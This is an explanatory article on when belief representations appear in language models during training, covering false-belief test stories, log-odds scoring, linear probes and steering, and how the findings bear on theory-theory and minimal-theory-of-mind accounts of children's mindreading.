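# When belief representations appear in language models, and which theory of mindreading development their order fits

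## False-belief tests, probes and training checkpoints

Mindreading, also called theory of mind or mentalizing, is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to use these to predict what they will do. Developmental psychologists have argued for more than forty years about how children acquire it, and especially about when they understand that another person can believe something false. Researchers now give the tests used in that debate to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during its training. Researchers can use these to find when the model's answers begin to depend on what a character believes, and to ask whether the order of events resembles the one that some theory of child development describes. The comparison needs care because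 the theories are about humans.

### The false-belief task

In the early 1980s Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, whose chocolate is in a blue cupboard. While he is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green one. The children were asked where Maxi will look for it. To answer correctly that he will look in the blue cupboard, a child has to distinguish where Maxi thinks the chocolate is from where it actually is. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, report that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

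A false-belief story alone proves little, since anyone who always names the first hiding place will pass. Researchers therefore pair it with a true-belief condition, a matched story in which the character sees the change. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses a pair about Sean, who puts his book in a box. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen, and Anna moves the book to a basket while he is out. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. Both versions end with Sean back in the room, wanting to read. The right answer is the box in the false-belief version and the basket in the true-belief version. Because Sean leaves the room in both, a rule such as "if someone went out, name the old place" gives the wrong answer in the true-belief version.

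Someone who always says "box" gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong, for 50% overall. Someone who always reports the real location also scores 50%, but gets the false-belief stories wrong instead. Belief sensitivity, meaning any dependence of the answers on what the character believes, shows up as a difference in answers between the two conditions. A respondent can have it even if their overall accuracy is poor.

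Trott and colleagues acknowledge two long-standing criticisms of the false-belief task. It covers beliefs but not emotions or intentions. Success also depends on abilities other than reasoning about belief, such as executive function, the set of skills people use to hold information in mind and suppress a tempting response. A child or a model can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to belief.

### Tokens, checkpoints and the stages of training

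A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine how it calculates these probabilities. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on a very large body of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved at one point during pretraining. A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model, and post-training then turns it into an assistant.

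Post-training commonly has several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The scores may come from a second model trained on human ratings or from a program that checks, for example, a mathematical answer.

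Most of the evidence on training over time comes from the OLMo 2 family. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list five stages in its training: pretraining, mid-training meant to add specialised knowledge, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate scoring model) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) studies the same family and calls pretraining stage 1 and mid-training stage 2.

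Training progress is measured in tokens, which can't be converted into a child's age. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten, while GPT-3, the OpenAI model they tested, had been trained on more than 200 billion. A theory about four-year-olds may predict the order in which abilities appear in a model, but not the token counts at which they appear, so the comparison relies mostly on order.

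The choice of checkpoints affects which changes researchers can see. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 50 checkpoints from the pretraining of each OLMo 2 size, evenly spaced by token count, and confirmed on the 7-billion-parameter model that these gave much the same curve as the full set. Rivière and colleagues spaced theirs logarithmically, with many early in pretraining and few late. With this spacing, a late change may look more sudden than it was because the measurements around it are far apart.

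### The two story sets

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from the stories that Trott and colleagues wrote for their 2022 study. There are 12 scenarios like the one about Sean, each in 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. Four two-way choices produce the 16 versions:

- the knowledge state, which is true belief or false belief;
- the cue in the final sentence, which either names the belief, as in "Sean thinks the book is in the" (an explicit cue), or mentions only an action, as when Sean "goes to get the book from the" place that the model must supply (an implicit cue);
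- which of the two locations the passage mentions first;
- which of them it mentions last.

Every passage mentions each location twice, so word counts don't reveal the answer. The order of mention is crossed with every other factor, so a model that merely repeats the most recently mentioned location scores 50% in both knowledge states. This order affects answers so strongly that most later analyses split their results by it.

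The set has only 48 passages for each combination of knowledge state and cue, so one passage shifts a score by about two percentage points. The 48 passages are four variants of each of 12 stories, which makes them less informative than 48 unrelated stories would be. Differences of a few points between checkpoints or models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The test's stories have the advantage of being new. Trott and colleagues wrote the stories themselves so that none could have been in GPT-3's training data, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues later searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find them. They also point out that the format closely follows the well-known 1985 story of Sally and Anne, which used two dolls. A model could therefore have learned the format from other texts even if these stories were not in its training data.

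The set also comes with a human baseline of 82.7%, which later papers plot as a line on their graphs. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and gave each a single passage. They excluded 543 people, 513 of them because they could not say where the object had been at the start and at the end. Accuracy before exclusions was 55.8%. The 82.7% baseline therefore describes people who had followed the story, which seems the right comparison, though they are a selected group. GPT-3 scored 74.5% on the same passages.

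The second set, BigToM, is the basis for most of the work on internal activations. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) started with a causal template that had slots for a context, what the character wants, what she perceives and does, what she believes as a result, and a causal event that changes the world. GPT-4 then filled each slot with a sentence. In the standard example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One more sentence sets the condition by stating whether Noor sees the swap.

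Gandhi and colleagues created 25 conditions from each of 200 filled templates, for 5,000 items in all. In the forward-belief task, which the probing studies use, the model must infer what Noor believes from what she perceived. In the forward-action task, it must predict her next action, and in the backward-belief task, it must infer her belief from an observed action. Some control conditions replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Two of the authors checked 100 templates and judged that 92% and 96% of them followed the intended structure, so the set contains some faulty items.

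In BigToM, the phrase about not seeing the swap is close to a label for the false-belief condition, so a system could learn to answer with the state before the swap whenever such a phrase appears. The Sean stories don't offer this shortcut, because the reader has to work out from the order of events what Sean missed.

### From two probabilities to a scored answer

A base model does not answer questions in any reliable way, but it does give a probability to every possible continuation. To score it, researchers present a passage up to the last "the" and read off the probabilities of the start location and the end location. The log-odds are then

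$$\text{log-odds} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

Suppose a model reads the false-belief story about Sean and gives "box" a probability of 0.12 and "basket" 0.03. The ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2. A positive value means the model favours the start location, which is correct for this story. The table shows this case and three others, all with invented numbers.

| Model | Story | p(box) | p(basket) | Log-odds | Answer | Score |
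|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | False belief | 0.12 | 0.03 | +2 | box | correct |
| A | True belief | 0.06 | 0.24 | −2 | basket | correct |
| B | False belief | 0.16 | 0.02 | +3 | box | correct |
| B | True belief | 0.10 | 0.05 | +1 | box | wrong |

Model B says "box" both times and scores 50%, the same as a respondent who ignores Sean. But its log-odds fall from 3 to 1 when Sean sees the move, so it is sensitive to his belief, though not enough to overcome its bias towards the box. Accuracy does not capture this sensitivity, so Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, test separately whether a statistical model of the log-odds fits better when it includes the knowledge state. By that test, 14 of their 41 models were sensitive to belief, while average accuracy across all 41 was only 56.4%.

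Scoring details differ between papers. Rivière and colleagues use base 2 for the logarithm; another base would rescale the values but not change their signs, which determine the scored answers. Some location words span several tokens, and both papers led by Trott add up the tokens' log probabilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for the chance that the model is starting a longer word with the same beginning. They also report a strict score, which counts a scenario as correct only if the model gets it right under both cues. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure, rather than the usual 50%.

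The method forces a choice between two words, but the model might assign a higher probability to a third. Trott and colleagues checked this for GPT-3 by having it generate its most probable next word. Accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 74.5% for the forced choice, so the restriction made little difference, at least for that model.

### Training a probe

A language model computes its answer through many layers, and at each layer every token has a vector of activations, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from such a vector. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) built belief probes from BigToM stories, and Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the method to 12 models.

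1. Pair each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and run the text through the model. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.
2. Record the activation vector $a$ at the last token. Zhu and colleagues take it from each attention head, a component that carries information from one token position to another. Bortoletto and colleagues take it from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.
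3. Label the pair as true or false from some point of view.
4. Fit a weight for every number in the vector, and a constant $b$, so that $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$ comes as close as possible to the labels. Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true.
5. Measure accuracy on stories that played no part in the fitting.

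The two kinds of probe differ in the point of view used in step 3. A protagonist probe learns to predict whether the statement is true according to Noor, while an oracle probe learns to predict whether it is true according to a reader who knows everything.

| Story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false |
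| Noor does not see it | almond milk | false | true |
| Noor does not see it | oat milk | true | false |

The oracle label depends only on the statement and the event, not on what Noor saw. The protagonist label depends on the combination of two facts: whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement fits the real milk. If the activations held these facts only separately, a linear probe could not predict this label in all four cases. A linear probe adds up weighted features, so its totals for the first and fourth rows would have the same sum as its totals for the second and third. But the labels require both totals in one pair to be high and both in the other to be low, which is impossible with any weights. So when a linear protagonist probe succeeds across all four cases, the network has already combined what the character saw with what the statement claims. This is more than a record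 of the facts, although it may still be much less than a concept of belief.

Probes have a well-known weakness in their flexibility. The largest in the study by Bortoletto and colleagues has 16,385 parameters, while 200 templates with two versions and two statements each give only 800 examples. A linear classifier with so many more parameters than examples can usually fit any labels, even meaningless ones. Following a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, Bortoletto and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels at random and retrained the same probes. If a probe still scored well, its accuracy would come from its own capacity or a flaw in the procedure. The probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

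Bortoletto and colleagues take this result as evidence that their probes do not rely on spurious correlations, which seems too strong a conclusion. Shuffling breaks every link between labels and stories, shallow or deep. If the real probe relied on the words "does not see" together with the wording of the statement, the probe trained on shuffled labels would also fall to chance. The control shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the belief label and generalizes to new stories. Identifying that information requires other tests, such as changing the prompt without changing its meaning.

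### Decodable, used, reported

Papers in this field readily switch between three claims that need separate evidence. The first, tested with probes, is that information about a character's belief can be decoded from the model's activations. The second is that the model uses this information to produce its answer. The third, measured with false-belief tasks, is that the model's answers reflect the character's belief.

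Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, usually answered questions about false beliefs incorrectly even though the protagonist's belief could be decoded from its attention heads. Linear probes could not read the belief from most heads, but they exceeded 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. The model's own answers to forward-belief questions were correct in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief stories, well below the 50% expected by chance.

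Finding out whether a model uses a belief representation requires intervening on its activations. Zhu and colleagues added different directions to the activations and measured the effect on the model's answers. False-belief accuracy was 33% with a random direction and 30% with the direction from the plain protagonist probe. A direction representing "true for the protagonist and false for the oracle" raised it to 66%, while true-belief accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. The plain protagonist probe had decoded beliefs successfully, but adding its direction did not improve the answers, which is a good reason not to infer that a model uses information just because a probe can decode it.

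Even the successful intervention shows only that the answers change when researchers push the model's activations along that direction. It doesn't show whether the unmodified model relies on the same direction, and here the unmodified model mostly answered wrongly. Researchers must also check what the direction represents. Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered a version of OLMo 2 with the difference between its activations for explicit and for implicit cues, and the answers changed. Their result concerns the influence of the word "thinks", not of Sean's belief.

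Correct answers on false-belief tests do not guarantee that a model represents beliefs, because it can do well by relying on stock phrases in the stories.

### Why the models are small and old

The models in this literature are mainly Pythia, Llama-2 and OLMo 2, which are not among the strongest models of 2026. They were not the strongest on BigToM in 2023 either. GPT-4 already answered 98% of the false-belief questions in the forward-belief task correctly, according to the comparison reported by Zhu and colleagues.

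A study of development needs intermediate checkpoints, and Rivière and colleagues say they restricted themselves to model families that publish them, which led them to OLMo 2 and Pythia. Pythia models saw roughly a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 models of similar size, so comparing the two families can begin to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data. Bortoletto and colleagues chose Llama-2, which has no public checkpoints, because it comes in several sizes, each as a base model and as a tuned chat model. They chose Pythia for its range of sizes and because its training text is public, which allowed them to rule out that it contained BigToM. They could not rule this out for Llama-2, which was released after BigToM.

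None of this is possible with commercial models. Trott and colleagues complain in their 2026 survey that most providers of closed models do not disclose a model's size, number of training tokens or tuning details, and that they withdraw models without regard for researchers who want to repeat an experiment. The version of GPT-3 used in the 2022 study is no longer available. A probe also needs the model's activations, which a service that returns only text does not supply.

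Bortoletto and colleagues probed only finished models, even in the Pythia family, where they could have used checkpoints. The two checkpoint studies of OLMo 2 tracked its answers through pretraining but trained no belief probes. The probe evidence on how belief representations develop therefore comes from comparing models of different sizes, which is not equivalent to following one model through training.

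## The view that belief understanding arrives by conceptual change

The order in which abilities appear in a language model can support a theory of child development only if the theory predicts an order. Theory-theory predicts one. It holds that children understand other people using something like a scientific theory of the mind, which they revise when evidence contradicts it. On this view, a revision at about age four gives them a new concept, that of a belief as a representation of the world that can be wrong.

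### A theory that children revise

In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman (2012) restate theory-theory, a position that they and several other psychologists had been developing for twenty years. They define a theory as a connected set of causal ideas about a domain, often involving things nobody can observe, such as desires and beliefs. A child with a theory of mind can use it to predict what people will do, explain what they did and work out what they would have done if they had known more. Evidence can change even the theory's most general principles. This distinguishes theory-theory from the idea of an innate module, whose principles don't change with experience, and from accounts in which children only collect associations between particular inputs.

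Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff took the comparison with science literally in their 1997 book. The critical review *Theory Theory To The Max* quotes a passage in which they describe everyday adult understanding as just the theory most people have reached by the age when they stop theorizing.

On this view, a young child can understand Maxi's desire for chocolate as a pull towards a real thing, and can expect him to go wherever that thing is. Together with some notion of what Maxi can see, this is usually enough to predict what he will do. It fails when Maxi is mistaken, because the child has no way to represent the chocolate as being in the blue cupboard only according to Maxi. To do that, the child needs the idea that Maxi has a mental picture of the kitchen that may differ from the real kitchen.

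In 1991, Josef Perner described the change as a shift from a situation-based to a representation-based understanding of behaviour. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, calls the new concept "meta-representational", meaning that the child represents the fact that someone represents the world in a certain way. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) say the standard view is that the evidence shows a deep conceptual change, or even a revolution. This view is compatible with three-year-olds knowing something about minds. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they are surprisingly good at telling a thought about a dog from a real dog.

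### The age curve

Wimmer and Perner based the Maxi experiment on the idea that to understand someone's wrong belief, a child must explicitly represent that it is wrong relative to what the child knows. They explain this in their study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reproduces. Older children succeeded more often, as one would expect if the youngest lacked the concept, but the task could also have been too hard for the youngest in some other way.

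*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled the studies available by January 1998 to see whether young children's errors disappeared in easier versions of the false-belief task. The 77 reports contained 591 conditions, where a condition is one group of children who received one version of the task. The main analysis used 362 well-controlled conditions about another person's false belief. Children in these conditions answered 98% of the control questions correctly, such as where an object really was, so most of their false-belief errors did not come from losing track of the story.

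With $p$ for the proportion of correct answers, the best-fitting curve was

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.96 + 0.09 \times \text{age in months}$$

This works out at about 33% correct at 36 months, 50% at 44 months and 75% at 56 months. Children scored significantly below chance up to 41 months and significantly above it from 48 months. The low scores matter for the theory because children who guessed would get half the answers right, so a group that gets only a third right must be making a systematic error. Typically, they name the object's real location.

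Children can make this error even when they only have to repeat what someone said. Wellman and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by John Flavell and colleagues in which three-year-olds knew that a hidden cup was blue. A woman called Ellie, who couldn't see the cup, said she thought it was white. When the experimenter asked what Ellie thought, the children systematically said blue.

Many features of the task made no reliable difference to the curve. Wellman and colleagues found much the same results whether the question was about where the character will look or what he thinks, and whether someone had moved an object or filled a crayon box with candies. Children were also about as bad at reporting their own earlier false beliefs as at attributing false beliefs to others. Some changes helped. If 50% of children pass the ordinary version, about 66% pass when the story presents the move as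 a deliberate trick, and 68% when the object no longer exists at the time of the question. Results also varied by country. At an age when 50% of American children pass, 69% of children in Australia and 40% in Japan do.

These aids helped older children as much as younger ones. Even with the most helpful values of three such factors combined, the fitted model predicted that children would perform reliably above chance only from 40 months. This is an extrapolation, because no study had tested all the aids together. The closest was an experiment by Jacqueline Woolley that used three of them with children averaging 39 months. The children answered 14 of 38 questions correctly.

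A more basic doubt is whether the older children's success shows that they understand belief. In 98% of the conditions, the child chose between only two answers. Medical Xpress (2021) reports experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius that added a third, empty box. Young children then split their answers evenly between the box where Maxi had left the chocolate and the irrelevant empty one. They may have reasoned only that Maxi did not see the move and so would choose the wrong box, without working out what he believes. If so, the curve shows when children acquire something weaker than a concept of belief. The same doubt applies to the stories about Sean that researchers give to language models, since these also have only two locations. Adding a third location would help to resolve it.

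### The order of insights

False belief is one step in a longer sequence. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five tasks, which preschoolers in the United States solve in this order:

1. Diverse desires: two people can want different things.
2. Diverse beliefs: two people can have different beliefs about the same situation.
3. Knowledge access: something can be true without a person knowing it.
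4. False belief: something can be true while a person believes otherwise.
5. Hidden emotion: a person can feel one thing and show another.

Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues say in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies* that early theory-of-mind development fits a Guttman scale, in which a child who passes a harder task will generally also pass the easier ones. Australian and German preschoolers pass the tasks in the same order. *Skalierung von "Theory of Mind"-Aufgaben* reports this order for 107 German children aged three to five, though the scale fitted better when the experimenters gave the tasks in order of difficulty.

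Experience affects both the timing and the order. According to Gopnik and Wellman, deaf children of hearing parents go through the five steps in the usual order but need 12 to 15 years for what takes hearing children five or six. Deaf children who learn sign language from deaf parents are not delayed, which suggests that the cause is a lack of conversation. Chinese children, like Western children, understand diverse desires first, but they grasp knowledge access before diverse beliefs. Gopnik and Wellman relate this to how parents talk, since Chinese parents comment mostly on knowing and American parents more on thinking. *The Mind Behind the Message*, by Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, adds sarcasm as a sixth step and mentions an earlier finding that the order differs in children with autism.

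Gopnik and Wellman count this cultural variation in favour of their view, because a learner who revises theories in the light of evidence should be affected by which evidence she gets. This also makes the view harder to refute, since it fits both a fixed order and one that varies with experience. A language model's experience is text, which differs more from any childhood than Chinese and American childhoods differ from each other. The safest parts of the order to apply to models are the ones both cultures share, namely that desires come first and false belief comes after knowledge access.

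### Revision by degrees

The talk of a revolution suggests an abrupt change, but the Bayesian version of theory-theory doesn't need one. Gopnik and Wellman describe learning by Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid E) \propto P(E \mid H)\,P(H)$$

where $P(H)$ is how probable a hypothesis was before the evidence, $P(E \mid H)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(H \mid E)$ is how probable the hypothesis is afterwards.

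Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child considers two hypotheses: people look for things where the things are, or people look where they think the things are. She gives the second, the belief hypothesis, a probability of 0.05. Then she sees her father look for his keys in the wrong coat, and similar episodes follow, each twice as probable under the belief hypothesis as under the other. Each episode doubles the odds of the belief hypothesis, so its probability rises to 0.46 after four episodes, 0.63 after five and 0.93 after eight.

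How sudden this looks from outside depends on how she turns probabilities into answers. Her answers switch between the fourth and fifth episodes if she always uses the more probable hypothesis, but shift over the whole period if she uses each hypothesis as often as its probability warrants. Gopnik and Wellman favour the second possibility, which they call sampling, and cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues in support. The experimenter tipped one unseen chip from a bag of red and blue chips into a machine and asked four-year-olds several times which colour it was. With 80 red chips and 20 blue, the children said red about 80% of the time. A harder version used two bags, one with two blue chips and the other with 14 red and six blue, and the experimenter chose a bag at random. Most of the chips were red, but blue was more probable, at 65%, and the children's answers followed the probability.

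A language model's forced choice between "box" and "basket" can also flip from one checkpoint to the next even though the log-odds have been shifting steadily for a long time. A jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in what the model has learned.

Studies that follow individual children closely find both consistency and variation. In one that Gopnik and Wellman describe, Liu and colleagues gave almost 50 preschoolers 20 to 30 false-belief tasks each. About 65% of the children passed more than three quarters of their tasks, another 30% passed fewer than a quarter, and only three children fell in between. Yet every child gave some right and some wrong answers. Amsterlaw and Wellman (2006) asked three- and four-year-olds 24 times over six weeks to explain why a character was searching in the wrong place. Early on, the children more often appealed to the facts ("it's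 empty"), and later they more often mentioned ignorance or belief. Many gave two or three kinds of explanation on the same day.

Gopnik and Wellman also distinguish particular hypotheses, such as where a man will look for his keys, from a higher-level framework theory, which determines what kinds of hypothesis the child considers. Evidence about particular cases can gradually change the framework, and a new framework then affects many predictions together. A 1996 training study by Slaughter and Gopnik fits this account. Three-year-olds trained on belief also improved at saying how they had come to know something, but not at number conservation, the understanding that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are.

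### Four predictions for a training run

These claims are about children. The following predictions about checkpoints are extrapolations from them, and none appears in the works on child development described above.

1. **Desire and knowledge access come before false belief.** At some checkpoint the model should correctly say what a character wants, and whether she knows about a change, while it still fails false-belief stories. Similarly, a probe should be able to detect whether she saw the change at an earlier checkpoint than the one at which a protagonist probe succeeds.
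2. **Systematic reality-based errors come before success.** For a while, accuracy should be well below 50% on false-belief stories and well above 50% on the matched true-belief stories, with log-odds that favour the object's real location in both. This is the pattern of three-year-olds, who, according to Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), typically pass true-belief tasks, although other findings on those tasks are puzzling. It should hold whichever location the passage mentions last, since otherwise the model may only be repeating a recent word.
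3. **Several belief tasks change at about the same time.** Stories about moved objects, unexpected contents and a person's own past beliefs should improve over the same stretch of training. They should stay closer together than tasks of similar difficulty that don't involve belief.
4. **The transition is inconsistent.** Around the change, the model should answer some stories by belief and others by reality, and may switch back and forth on the same story between checkpoints. The share of belief-based answers should nevertheless rise.

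These patterns differ a good deal in how strongly they would support the theory. Knowledge access before false belief would be weak evidence, because almost any learner would show that order. Working out a character's belief requires combining what she saw with what happened. Inconsistent answers would also be weak evidence, since small changes in a model's preferences can flip several answers in a set as small as the Sean stories. Reality-based errors would be stronger evidence, because they require both a situation model, meaning a representation of where things in the story actually are, and a failure to take the character's view into account. A model that went straight from guessing to success would count against the theory, unless the checkpoints were too far apart to catch the errors.

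The view's most distinctive prediction is that results on different belief tasks change together, because a new general concept of belief should affect all of them. The Sean stories can test this only in part, because they vary the cue and the scenario but always involve an object that someone moves. A proper test would need to run several kinds of belief task at the same checkpoints.

### Whether belief tasks hang together

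This prediction also rests on the most disputed part of the evidence from children. If success on all belief tasks depends on one concept, children who have it should tend to pass all of them. But Osterhaus and colleagues note that other researchers, including Warnell and Redcay, have reported correlations that suggest low coherence, both among the early tasks and among more advanced ones.

The 2001 meta-analysis doesn't resolve this objection because it compares group averages. Suppose half of a group of children pass a moved-object task and half of the same group pass an unexpected-contents task. Nearly half of the children should pass both if the tasks depend on the same concept, but only a quarter will if the tasks are independent. The group averages are the same either way.

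Defenders of conceptual change reply with studies that gave several tasks to the same children. Gopnik and Wellman say that passing false-belief tasks is highly correlated with understanding that one's own beliefs have changed and that appearances can differ from reality. They add that theory-theorists always based their case on this whole group of abilities. They suggest that infants who seem sensitive to false beliefs may have pieces of this understanding that they only later connect.

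*Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues, 2015) extends the reply to a harder case, understanding that people believe things about an object only under some description of it. Oedipus believes that Jocasta is beautiful, and Jocasta is his mother, but it doesn't follow that he believes his mother is beautiful. Earlier studies had found that children who pass standard false-belief tasks still fail to understand this. Rakoczy and colleagues used a much simpler task in three experiments with 119 children aged three to six, and concluded that the two abilities emerge together.

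Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since a battery with only one or two questions per concept gives noisy scores, and noise lowers correlations. Age can also inflate correlations. Children get better at almost everything between three and six, so unrelated abilities will appear related unless researchers control for age. The training study by Slaughter and Gopnik therefore supports the reply better than a raw correlation does, because the improvement it found spread to a related ability but not to an unrelated one.

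The same problem is worse across checkpoints, because nearly all scores rise during pretraining and so correlate with each other over a run. A more informative test would be to train copies of a checkpoint further on one kind of belief story and see whether they improve on the other kinds but not on equally hard stories without beliefs.

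## The view that lean tracking comes first and full belief reasoning later

Children much younger than four sometimes seem to expect a mistaken person to act on her mistake, which is hard to explain if children acquire the concept of belief at about age four. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who saw a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than the green one, as if the correct choice surprised them. The pattern reversed when she had seen the move. Yet three-year-olds give the wrong answer when an experimenter asks them about such a story.

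In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009), Apperly and Butterfill proposed that both results are genuine because they come from different systems. One system appears in infancy, works quickly and tracks something simpler than belief. The other develops from about age four and deals with beliefs proper, but it is slow and takes effort. Adults keep the early system alongside the later one, whereas according to theory-theory a child's new theory replaces her old one.

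### Efficient and flexible systems

Some of the evidence for this view comes from adults. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants took longer to find a ball when an onlooker was wrong about where it was, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to their task. This suggests that participants tracked the onlooker's belief automatically. But in other experiments, adults answered unexpected questions about someone's belief more slowly than matched questions about reality, which suggests that they had not worked out the belief until asked.

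Apperly and Butterfill argue that reasoning about beliefs is necessarily demanding. Suppose a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, takes them for sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. To explain this, an observer has to combine what she sees, believes and wants into an account that shows why her action is reasonable. Almost any fact could be relevant, and she could believe anything the observer can think. A system fast enough to keep up with a conversation or a football match can't do all this, so it must work with something more limited.

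Apperly and Butterfill model this arrangement on how people track number. Infants of 14 months who have seen two or three objects go into a box tend to search it two or three times, but after seeing four they tend to search only once. Adults who have no time to count are also precise only up to three or four items. Learning to count therefore gives people a more powerful system without removing the limited one. Apperly and Butterfill call this kind of characteristic failure a signature limit, and they propose looking for one in belief tracking.

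### The four principles of minimal theory of mind

Someone who knows nothing about toxins can still avoid most bad food by its smell. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether an infant or a chimpanzee could similarly track beliefs without representing them, by relying on something that correlates with them. Their answer, minimal theory of mind, consists of four principles.

1. **Goal-directed action.** Bodily movements form units that are directed to outcomes. The goal of a reach is the outcome that such reaches have the function of bringing about, so an observer can identify the goal without attributing an intention.
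2. **Encountering.** An agent's field is the set of objects that are near enough, well enough lit and not hidden by a barrier. She encounters an object when it is in her field, and she can't direct an action at an object that she has never encountered.
3. **Registration as a condition of success.** An agent registers an object at a location if she most recently encountered it there. An action aimed at that object succeeds only if she registers it where it really is.
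4. **Registration as a cause of action.** When an agent acts on an object, she acts as if it were where she registers it.

In symbols, let $F_u(a)$ be agent $a$'s field at time $u$ and $L_u(o)$ the location of object $o$ at that time. The place where she registers the object at time $t$ is then

$$R_t(a,o) = L_s(o), \quad \text{where } s = \max\{u \le t : o \in F_u(a)\}$$

The action can succeed only if $R_t(a,o) = L_t(o)$, and she will direct it to $R_t(a,o)$ whether or not this condition holds.

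An experiment with chimpanzees shows what registration adds to encountering. A subordinate chimpanzee watched as a dominant rival saw food being hidden. The food was then moved, either in view of both animals or while the rival's view was blocked. Subordinates went for the food more often when the rival had missed the move. The condition of success can explain this difference, because a rival who missed the move no longer registered the food correctly, even though he had encountered it in both cases. This condition lets a subordinate predict that the rival will fail, but predicting where he will search takes the fourth principle.

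Butterfill and Apperly say that the sequence is not meant to describe development or evolution. A model that came to represent encounters before registrations would therefore not confirm their account.

### A moved-object story, event by event

The story of Sean and his book shows how much the four principles can explain. In the table, Sean's registration of the book changes only when he encounters it.

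| Version | Event | Where the book is | Where Sean registers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sean puts the book in the box | box | box |
| False belief | Sean goes to the kitchen | box | box |
| False belief | Anna moves the book | basket | box |
| False belief | Sean returns, wanting to read | basket | box |
| True belief | Sean puts the book in the box | box | box |
| True belief | Anna moves the book while he watches | basket | basket |
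| True belief | Sean goes to the kitchen | basket | basket |
| True belief | Sean returns, wanting to read | basket | basket |

Sean's goal involves the book, and he has encountered it, so he can act on it. In the false-belief version, the condition of success implies that his first attempt will fail, and the principle about causes implies that he will go to the box. In the true-belief version, he will go to the basket and find the book. Both predictions are right as long as Sean can't see into the basket when he comes back, because if he could, he would encounter the book again.

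The same method works for Noor, the barista in BigToM, if registration covers an object's properties as well as its location, an extension that Butterfill and Apperly allow. Noor last encountered the pitcher when it held oat milk, so she will act as if it still does.

An even simpler possibility is that people use a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". Someone using this rule would give the same answers about Sean, but would link what he did to what he will do without attributing any state to him. Apperly and Butterfill think interference can show whether people are using such a rule or representing another person's state. If an onlooker's mistake slows people down when they look for a ball themselves, they must have represented where the ball is for her, which a rule that only connects behaviours would not lead them to do.

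### What registration cannot capture

Butterfill and Apperly illustrate the main signature limit with a man called Mitch, who believes that Charly is in Baltimore. Charly is also Samantha, but Mitch may not know this, so it doesn't follow that he believes Samantha is in Baltimore. However, registration is a relation to the person, whatever Mitch calls her. If he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. An observer who tracks only registrations therefore can't understand why Mitch keeps looking for Samantha elsewhere.

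According to Apperly and Butterfill, lean tracking also can't handle beliefs that involve quantifiers, such as the belief that there is nothing in a box, and it probably can't handle complex combinations of properties. It can follow whether someone sees an object, but not how the object looks to her.

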